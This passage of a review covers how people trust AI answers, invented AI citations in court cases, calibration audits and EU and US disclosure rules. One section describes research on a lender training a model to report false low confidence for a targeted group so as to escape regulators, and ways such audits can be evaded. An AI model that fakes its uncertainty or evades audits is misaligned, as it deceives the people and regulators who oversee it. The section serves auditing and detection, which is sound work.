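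*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends that the AI explicitly abstain when its input is unsuitable, with a route to expert review. It also recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The experiments above used online tasks or written cases, so these records could provide the missing evidence from clinical practice. If a hospital also recorded each abstention message, it could compare clinicians' decisions before and after the message appeared and see whether they were dropping needed treatments.

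## How trust passes from one answer, task or source to another

People seldom judge an AI's answer entirely on its own. In the finance experiment described earlier, an AI's abstentions changed how self-rated experts treated its later advice. Researchers call this carryover of trust or distrust "trust transfer". Much of the theory comes from research on marketing and online shopping. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) studied how a link from a trusted website affects a shopper's first judgment of an unfamiliar business.

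According to one theory, people who know nothing about a business judge it by its apparent relationship with something they already trust. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, expected trust to spread between organizations that seem to interact and be similar, because people then treat them as a group. In an early test, 114 people visited the websites of a trusted computing magazine and an unknown laptop seller. A link between the sites made the two organizations seem to interact more, but not seem more alike. People who perceived more interaction trusted the seller more, but perceived similarity had no such effect.

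Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, apply the theory of trust transfer to chatbots. People's trust in the internet, a phone or a search engine can carry over to a chatbot they have not yet used. Sun, Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that trust transfers more strongly between similar tasks.

Trust or distrust can carry over in four ways, and each is reasonable under some conditions:

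| Transfer | Example | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | A wrong finding this morning makes a doctor doubt the model this afternoon | The model is the same and the cases are alike |
| Between tasks | Mistakes in arithmetic make a user doubt a chatbot's history answers | One weakness affects both tasks |
| Between systems | False alarms from one monitor make a nurse ignore the monitor beside it | The monitors share a sensor, data or a design |
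| From a source to a claim | A judge believes a citation because a lawyer signed the brief | The lawyer checked the citation |

### Five confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to measure how trust transfers over time. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence in it. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

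In normal rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Every answer above 55% was right, so the scores understated the AI's accuracy in that range, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of them correctly.

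The control group saw only normal rounds. For a second group, rounds 11 to 15 contained wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, while the control group bet an average of 7 cents and judged 89% correctly. An analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors found a drop of 1.4 cents.

A third group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. This underconfidence lowered bets much less than the confident errors did, but it lowered earnings by a similar amount. After round 15, the control group gained 5.2 cents per round, compared with 4.2 cents for the group that had seen underconfident answers and 4.0 cents for the group that had seen confident errors. A developer who measured only trust would underestimate the harm from confidence scores that are too low.

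Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgments after round 40 | Gain per round after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 84% | 2.9 |

The drop in bets after a single error could be due to chance. After five errors, people eventually relearned to judge answers almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet less and had not regained the confidence to act on their judgment. The groups were small, so the differences between neighboring rows are unreliable. All the experiments together produced about 18,000 rounds, equivalent to 300 people playing 60 each.

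People's earlier experience also helped predict their bets. A statistical model that used only the AI's current confidence predicted bets with an average error of 2.9 cents, and adding the person's history reduced this to 2.0 cents. Two users with different histories can therefore make different decisions when shown the same score. This is another problem for Vodrahalli and colleagues' proposal to exaggerate confidence.

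The game lasted less than seven minutes on average and revealed every result immediately. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week may forget its errors or never discover them.

### From one task to another

In another version of the game, participants answered a mix of mathematics and trivia questions, each labeled by type. The AI made confident errors on only one type. Afterward, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so the loss of trust on the unaffected type was more than half as large. Participants did distinguish between the two types, but the labels probably made this easier than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

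Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, studied tasks that differed more from one another. They had 240 people use one simulated assistant to find grammar errors, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures, and the order of the tasks varied. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

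When people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Using the 3-point figure, someone who finished the grammar task thinking the AI was 80% accurate would start the trip-planning task with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who finished at 40%. Some of this link may reflect a general optimism about AI that raises both estimates. The increase was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis and 3.0 points in one that allowed for stable differences between people. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task had no separate effect once the analysis included what people believed about it.

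Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict. The participants knew they were using the same assistant and had no reason to think its abilities on different tasks were unrelated, so some carryover was sensible. Carryover becomes harmful when a user has good evidence about the new task and still relies on the old impression.

People were also slow to revise their estimates within a task. Under the Bayesian rule the study used, the change after each answer should be

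(result − current estimate) / (n + t),

where the result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far in the task, and n is how many earlier answers the person's starting belief is worth. Suppose someone starts at 60%, n is 9 and the first answer is wrong. The estimate should fall by 60/10 = 6 points, to 54%. Participants moved about half as far as the rule required, which here would leave the estimate at 57%. Biswas and colleagues inferred n by asking people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their minds, so participants were slow even by their own standards.

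Slow revision may help explain why bets in the other study recovered so gradually, though it can't explain why they fell so quickly. It also matters because people acted on their estimates. A 10-point rise in their estimate of the AI's accuracy increased the odds that they let it answer by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in their confidence in themselves lowered those odds by about 14%. Users could therefore rely too much on a chatbot's medical answers because it writes fluently, at least until they have seen enough of those answers go wrong.

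### Several aids side by side

A doctor who finds one of a hospital's AI tools unreliable has to decide how much to trust the others. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe two strategies, component-specific trust and system-wide trust. When a car's adaptive cruise control fails, a driver using the first strategy loses trust only in that feature, while a driver using the second also loses trust in the car's other automated features.

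Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested these strategies with 36 people who monitored two gauges while flying a simulated drone. Each gauge had an automated aid that warned of problems, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants tended to treat the two aids as a unit, so the worse aid reduced trust in the better one.

With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes follow-up experiments in which one of four or one of eight aids was unreliable. Trust still fell across the whole system. In the experiment with eight aids, false alarms spread distrust more than missed problems did. A tool that raises too many false alarms could therefore make staff pay less attention to a good tool used alongside it.

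Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 others to imagine a trip in a rental car. Some people in each group, chosen at random, also imagined a failure, which was oxygen masks dropping by mistake on the flight or a faulty fuel light in the car. They reported less trust in the equipment overall, including unrelated devices such as the landing gear or the brakes, than people who imagined no failure. The main statistical test pooled the failed device with the four working ones, so it doesn't show how far trust in the working ones fell. People who said they felt negative about failing automation lost more trust, while age, gender and income made no clear difference. These were answers about imaginary events, and people might behave differently in real ones.

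Recent experiments suggest that people's distrust also spreads from one AI system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. They also describe work by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. People generalized less from one human's behavior to other humans. A developer whose model abstains when it should may therefore still lose users because of a competitor's confident mistakes.

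### Invented citations in court

Trust in a person can also pass to a claim that a chatbot invented, when that person shares it. The recipient may rely on the sender's reputation without knowing that an AI was involved. Similarly, one program can accept another's output too readily because it looks clean.

Court filings are unusually good evidence of this, because judges can demand sworn explanations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of these decisions involve people representing themselves. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

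The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and does not consider the total large.

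The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin apparently found many older cases late, so the counts for recent quarters may rise too. The database also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed.

An order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) shows how one set of citations passed through several people. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, two law firms represented the same client. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to the other firm without mentioning AI. The second firm used the outline in the ten-page brief, which went to a special master, a retired judge handling part of the case. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least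 two of the cases did not exist.

The sworn statements and the order show why each recipient accepted the citations and what they checked:

| Recipient | Reason for accepting the citations | What the recipient checked |
|---|---|---|
| Associate who drafted the brief | Had worked at the sender's firm, respected its standards and believed someone there had checked the outline | Only the cases the associate had found independently |
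| Partner at the associate's firm | Had long experience of working with the sender, and presumed a citation check would take place before filing | The general argument and factual examples |
| Special master | Found the cited authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing | Looked up several decisions and couldn't confirm two |
| The same associate and partner, after the special master's query | The partner thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations and caused by formatting and filing difficulties | The associate confirmed the replacement text for the two |

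Each lawyer in this chain inferred, without direct evidence, that someone else had checked the citations, based on a colleague's reputation or the usual division of work. The associate carefully checked other cases, which may have made the finished brief look more reliable than the outline.

Nine of the 27 citations were faulty, so a lawyer who looked up five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one bad one. That should have prompted a check of the rest, because they came from the same outline. Instead, the lawyers removed the two citations the special master had questioned and sent back a brief with about half a dozen other AI errors. The partner had a harmless explanation for the mistakes, so distrust did not spread to the other citations, whereas in the betting game it spread even to questions the errors had not affected.

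The special master struck the briefs, refused the client's request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that he had almost included the invented material in a judicial order.

The Georgia Supreme Court's May 2026 opinion in a murder case, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (FindLaw), describes how a prosecutor used AI to draft briefs opposing a new trial and a proposed order for the judge to issue, without verifying the citations. The judge's order denying the new trial then contained at least nine citations that either did not exist or did not support the stated point.

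Law & Crime reports that the proposed order was 37 pages long and the final one was 33, so someone seems to have edited it without removing the false citations. A reader of the final order would have seen them under a judge's name, with no sign of where they came from. The supreme court canceled the order, suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, and told the trial court not to let either side draft the replacement. It also urged trial judges to assume, when they review proposed orders, that AI may have helped write them.

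Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature on a court filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a more specific court rule, which requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Such a rule makes it clearer what the signer is promising, but the recipient still can't see whether the signer did the checking. Links to the cited decisions and a record of who had opened each one would give the next reader a way to check.

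An answer isn't necessarily reliable because it comes from a professional research tool. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research systems, even though they retrieve real documents. These rates count both incorrect answers and answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support, so they don't show how often the systems invented a case. Charlotin's database includes cases involving the legal products CoCounsel and LexisNexis.

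### News outlets named in wrong answers

When a chatbot attributes a false statement to a news outlet, the outlet's reputation can make the statement more believable. If readers discover the error, they may distrust the outlet, even if it never published the statement.

In audience research reported by the BBC, people blamed news providers as well as AI developers for errors in AI summaries. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC also reported on about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attribution, in 31%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so current rates may differ.

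Research on website links suggests why this could happen. Stewart and Zhang considered whether a link from an unknown site to a respected one might lower trust in the respected site as well as raise trust in the unknown one. Later research on such links found that trust rose in the less reputable organization and fell in the more reputable one. A chatbot that names a broadcaster can similarly appear connected to it, and the broadcaster may have no say in this.

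Surveys that ask people whom they blame don't measure how much trust an outlet loses. To measure that, researchers could show people the same wrong chatbot answer with or without the outlet's name, reveal the error, and then ask them to judge a real article from the outlet. A third group could see a link to the original report, to test whether people who can check the attribution blame the chatbot instead.

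## What outsiders can check and what providers must disclose

People who receive a model's answers can test its confidence without looking inside the model or getting token probabilities from the provider. They only need to record each answer, the confidence stated with it, and whether the answer was right.

Suppose a clinic has recorded 200 answers that a model labeled 90% confident, and 164 of them were right. That is 82%, when the label promised 180 right answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes fall short by chance, so the clinic has to compare the shortfall with the usual variation. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error of the observed rate is

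√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.021.

The observed accuracy is 8 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors, below the claimed accuracy. A calibrated model would do this badly only about 4 times in 10,000, so the label is almost certainly too high. The true accuracy of these answers is probably between 77% and 87%. If the clinic acts only on answers that are at least 85% likely to be right, it should check these answers before acting on them.

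The clinic should keep a separate count for each confidence level, because a model can be overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. But testing more levels makes a false alarm more likely. With ten levels, even a perfectly calibrated model will be off by at least two standard errors on one or more of them over a third of the time. A gap of 3.8 standard errors is too large to explain this way.

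Smaller gaps take more answers to detect. At a stated confidence of 90%, a gap of 8 percentage points amounts to two standard errors after about 56 answers, a gap of 3 points after 400, and a gap of 1 point after 3,600. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If the 200 answers came from ten documents, a single misread document could cause many of the errors.

### What the record misses

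The clinic can learn little about small groups from the record. If 20 of the 200 answers concerned children and 16 of those were right, the clinic couldn't tell whether the label was wrong for children, since a calibrated model would get 16 or fewer right 13% of the time. A good overall result can also hide a poor result for one group. A model that was right on 170 of 180 answers about adults and 10 of 20 about children would be right on 180 of 200 overall, matching the labeled 90%.

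The model may also change during the count. Suppose the provider replaced it after the first 100 answers, and the old version got 90 right while the new one got 74 of the next 100. The total is still 164 out of 200, or 82%, but that isn't the accuracy of either version. The 90% label was accurate for the old version and is 16 points too high for the new one. The clinic needs to record the model version with each answer, or at least the date, and start a new count after every update.

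Some outcomes never become known. If the model gave 400 answers with 90% confidence, and the clinic learned the results of only 200, of which 164 were right, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. Whether the known results represent the rest depends on why the clinic learned them. Staff will overestimate the error rate if they check only suspicious answers and underestimate it if they wait for complaints. Paying a specialist to check a random sample of answers avoids both problems, though a specialist can't settle every case.

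Abstentions leave the largest gap in what outsiders can check, because a withheld answer can't be marked right or wrong. A recipient who sees only "uncertain" can't test whether the model was in fact uncertain.

### Dishonest abstention

A company could exploit a model's reports of uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly might attract a regulator, so the lender has its model report that it is uncertain about them. The lender then sends them through a slow, demanding review that many will abandon, and the regulator sees fewer refusals.

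Rabanser and colleagues show that a provider can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting that group's outcomes correctly. The lender loses nothing, since it still knows who is likely to repay, and an audit of the model's accuracy finds nothing wrong. They tested this on several datasets:

| Task | Group made to look uncertain | Accuracy before and after | Average calibration error before and after | Calibration error at the targeted confidence level |
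|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan (2% of cases) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Predict income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs (8%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Estimate age from a photograph | White men (23%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |

Accuracy barely changed, but calibration got worse. The manipulated model is right about the targeted people much more often than its confidence implies, which is the reverse of the clinic's problem. The same comparison of confidence with results would reveal it. The applicants can't make that comparison because the lender shows them neither the confidence score nor the withheld prediction, but an auditor given both could.

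### Auditing calibration without seeing the model

The auditor starts with reference data, which are past cases with known outcomes, and measures the model's average calibration error on them. If confidence band b contains n_b of the N cases, this error is

Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|.

For example, suppose the lender's model gives 100 of 1,000 reference applicants a confidence of 60%. Fifty are genuinely doubtful, and the model is correct on 30 of them. The other 50 belong to the group the lender wants to avoid, and the model is correct on 47 of them. Accuracy in this band is therefore 77%, which is 17 percentage points above the stated confidence. If every other band is perfectly calibrated, the average calibration error is only 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017, which looks small. Rabanser and colleagues therefore apply the limit to each band separately, so this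 model would fail with a limit of 0.05.

The lender may refuse to hand over its model, which is a trade secret. If it sends the auditor only a list of scores, it could make them up. A zero-knowledge proof deals with both difficulties. It is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that hidden information has some property, without revealing anything else about it. The audit has four steps:

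1. The lender commits to a model, which fixes the model's internal numbers without showing them to the auditor.
2. For each reference case, the lender proves that the confidence score came from running the committed model on that case.
3. The lender proves which band each case belongs in, and updates three hidden totals for that band: the number of cases, the sum of their confidence scores and the number of correct predictions.
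4. The lender proves whether the gap in every band is below the agreed limit, and reveals only "pass" or "fail".

To commit the lender to a hidden value x, the auditor holds two secret numbers, K and Δ, and the lender holds x and a tag equal to K + Δx. Suppose x is 7, K is 20 and Δ is 5, so the tag is 55. If the lender later claims that x was 8, it needs a tag of 60, which it can't calculate without the auditor's numbers. The auditor can't work out x because it doesn't see the tag until the lender reveals a value. Real protocols use numbers far too large to guess.

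The audit has to test the calibration of the lender's model as well as check that the lender ran it correctly. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can always alter a standard neural network to change its confidence in a chosen region of cases and nowhere else. Checking the run alone would not reveal the change, because the altered network runs exactly as built.

Auditing a larger model takes more time and communication. On a laptop that simulated both parties, the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case. At that rate, 10,000 cases would take 70 minutes and 28 gigabytes. For the model that predicts age from photographs, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, so the same audit would take more than 38 days and nearly 13 terabytes. They suggest spreading the work over many computers or using less reference data,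 but a smaller set would contain fewer people from any small group.

### What the proof leaves uncovered

The audit can detect suppressed confidence only in groups that the reference data cover well. Suppose the auditor's data contain only 5 of the 50 targeted applicants, and the model is right about all five. The 60% band then has 35 correct predictions among 55 cases, or 64%, so the gap is about 4 points and the model passes. On every dataset they tested, Rabanser and colleagues found that detection got worse as they removed more of the targeted group from the reference data. An auditor therefore has to guess which groups a lender might want to avoid. The lender could supply the reference data more cheaply, but a dishonest lender would leave out the targeted group.

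A lender could also lower confidence by a smaller amount. This is harder to detect, but it works less well because the targeted applicants become harder to separate from people the model is confident about.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate. A failure doesn't prove dishonesty, since models often become miscalibrated by accident. A clinic or regulator may want to know about the miscalibration whatever its cause.

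The proof also covers only the model the lender committed to, which might not be the one it uses on customers. To rule this out, the lender would have to prove that each customer's result came from the committed model, which takes more computation for each case. Calibration also doesn't prevent a lender from setting its threshold too high or making the review after an abstention needlessly difficult.

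A model can be genuinely uncertain about a group because the provider collected poor data on that group. Its scores would be well calibrated and it would pass the audit, but it would still abstain more often for members of that group. Whether that is acceptable is partly a question for discrimination law.

### Selective abstention under UK law

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling a low-confidence prediction under UK law. With selective abstention, the system hides the prediction from the human decision-maker. With selective friction, it shows the prediction together with its confidence, as a warning to slow down. The paper favours friction, and its introduction calls selective abstention "not a lawful solution". Its detailed analysis supports a weaker conclusion, that abstention risks unlawful discrimination and would probably be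 hard to justify.

The first case study is consumer credit. People from groups that lenders have historically excluded often have incomplete or inaccurate credit records, so a model tends to be less confident about them and to abstain more often. These applicants wait longer for a decision, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get.

The second is content moderation on social media. A model may be less confident about posts by queer users or people of color, because its training data contained few such posts or because the people who labeled them were prejudiced. If the platform holds posts the model is unsure about for human review, these users lose their audience while they wait, and some lose income.

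The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two relevant kinds of discrimination. One is direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. The law allows almost no justification for it, but it would be difficult for a claimant to prove, because they would have to show that the AI's low confidence was so closely tied to the characteristic that it served as a substitute for it.

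Indirect discrimination is easier to show. It arises when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A confidence threshold applies to everyone. If a lender's model abstained on 30% of women and 10% of men, and each abstention delayed the decision by two weeks, those figures would be evidence of disadvantage. The lender could answer that accurate lending is a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues expect this defense to fail, because the harm to the group may outweigh the gain in accuracy and because friction might achieve the same aim with less harm.

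Sargeant and colleagues warn that if a lender tries to solve the problem by giving each group its own threshold, this explicit difference in treatment may itself be direct discrimination.

The best reply draws on their own concessions. They accept that human review may help the people it delays, since an experienced moderator can recognize cultural context that a model misses. They write that whether review helps or harms a group is an empirical question. They also accept that friction can discriminate, because it uses the same threshold and so flags the same people, and because a hurried reviewer may treat low confidence as a mark against the applicant. They cite research in which most people who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance or favored groups that were already advantaged.

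The comparison also mixes two changes: having a person decide instead of software, and hiding the prediction from that person. The first makes applicants wait longer, but under their definition of friction a person decides too. If both methods send a case to the same reviewer, they differ only in whether that reviewer sees the doubtful prediction. In the experiments with wildlife photographs and clinicians described earlier, people made worse decisions when they saw a prediction that was usually wrong. Such predictions may be most common for the groups a model has the least information about, so hiding them could discriminate less than showing them.

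Friction also depends on confidence scores that are well calibrated and haven't been manipulated. Sargeant and colleagues assume both conditions, but an outside audit would have to establish them. They recommend recording the model's confidence, why a case did or didn't trigger the intervention, and whether the person agreed with the model. A system that abstains could keep the same records. A regulator could then compare delays and final decisions across groups, which would be better evidence than a general preference for friction or abstention.

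### Disclosure duties in the European Union

Records and audits depend largely on what a provider chooses to share. The EU's AI Act will require some disclosure for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and many medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, which uses it.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions that come with the product to state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and information for interpreting the output "where applicable".

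None of this requires providers to report uncertainty for individual outputs. A provider could state that its model is 91% accurate on average without giving a confidence score for any prediction. The article doesn't mention calibration either. But if a system displays confidence scores, deployers have a good argument for asking how often answers scored at 90% are right, because the provider must help them interpret the system's output.

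The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A confidence score might help with all of this, but the article doesn't require one. Awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians who missed more treatments when an AI abstained had read beforehand that the abstention implied no opinion.

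Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026:

| High-risk system | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | From December 2, 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device | From August 2, 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterward |
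| Intended for use by public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even if it was already on the market |

A hospital could therefore use an older diagnostic system for years without receiving the new instructions, unless the system is intended for public authorities. The Commission may also limit these duties for products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard, and it has until August 2, 2027, to specify which products.

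Technical standards could make the duties more precise, for example by including calibration among the accuracy metrics. Providers that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had finished only one standard, on quality management.

Under the amended Act, if a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. The agreement could require a confidence field, which would help keep information about uncertainty from being lost between programs, but the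 Act does not mandate one. These duties start on the same dates as Articles 13 and 14.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Under Articles 13 and 14, the instructions go to the bank or hospital, and the oversight measures serve its staff. Second-hand recipients, such as loan applicants or patients, receive neither the average accuracy nor the uncertainty in their own case. Data protection law gives some of them another way to get information. Sargeant and colleagues describe an EU case confirming that people subject to a solely automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. They argue that this should include the uncertainty thresholds and the criteria for abstaining. An applicant would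 then learn how the system handles uncertainty, but not necessarily how uncertain the output was in their case.

### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no final general guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should tell users. Its draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is marked as nonbinding and not for implementation. It therefore can't oblige manufacturers to report uncertainty for each output, or even average accuracy, or to tell patients anything. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its "A-list". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

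In practice, the agency accepted notifications with no score for the individual scan when it cleared the chest X-ray software described earlier. The clearance summary gives error rates averaged over a test set. These rates can help a hospital choose a cut-off, but not judge a particular finding.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which became final in August 2025, addresses a different problem, models that change after approval. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes changes in advance and can then make them without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a plan includes performance requirements and either labeling or notification requirements for the changes. With such a notice, a clinic would know when to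 start a new count of right and wrong answers. The clinic would still need the count, because a device can meet an average performance target after an update and still report 90% confidence for answers that are right 74% of the time.

Regulation of devices that generate text is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how to regulate them and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterward. These devices can express uncertainty in words as well as numbers, so any rule on disclosing uncertainty would have to cover both.
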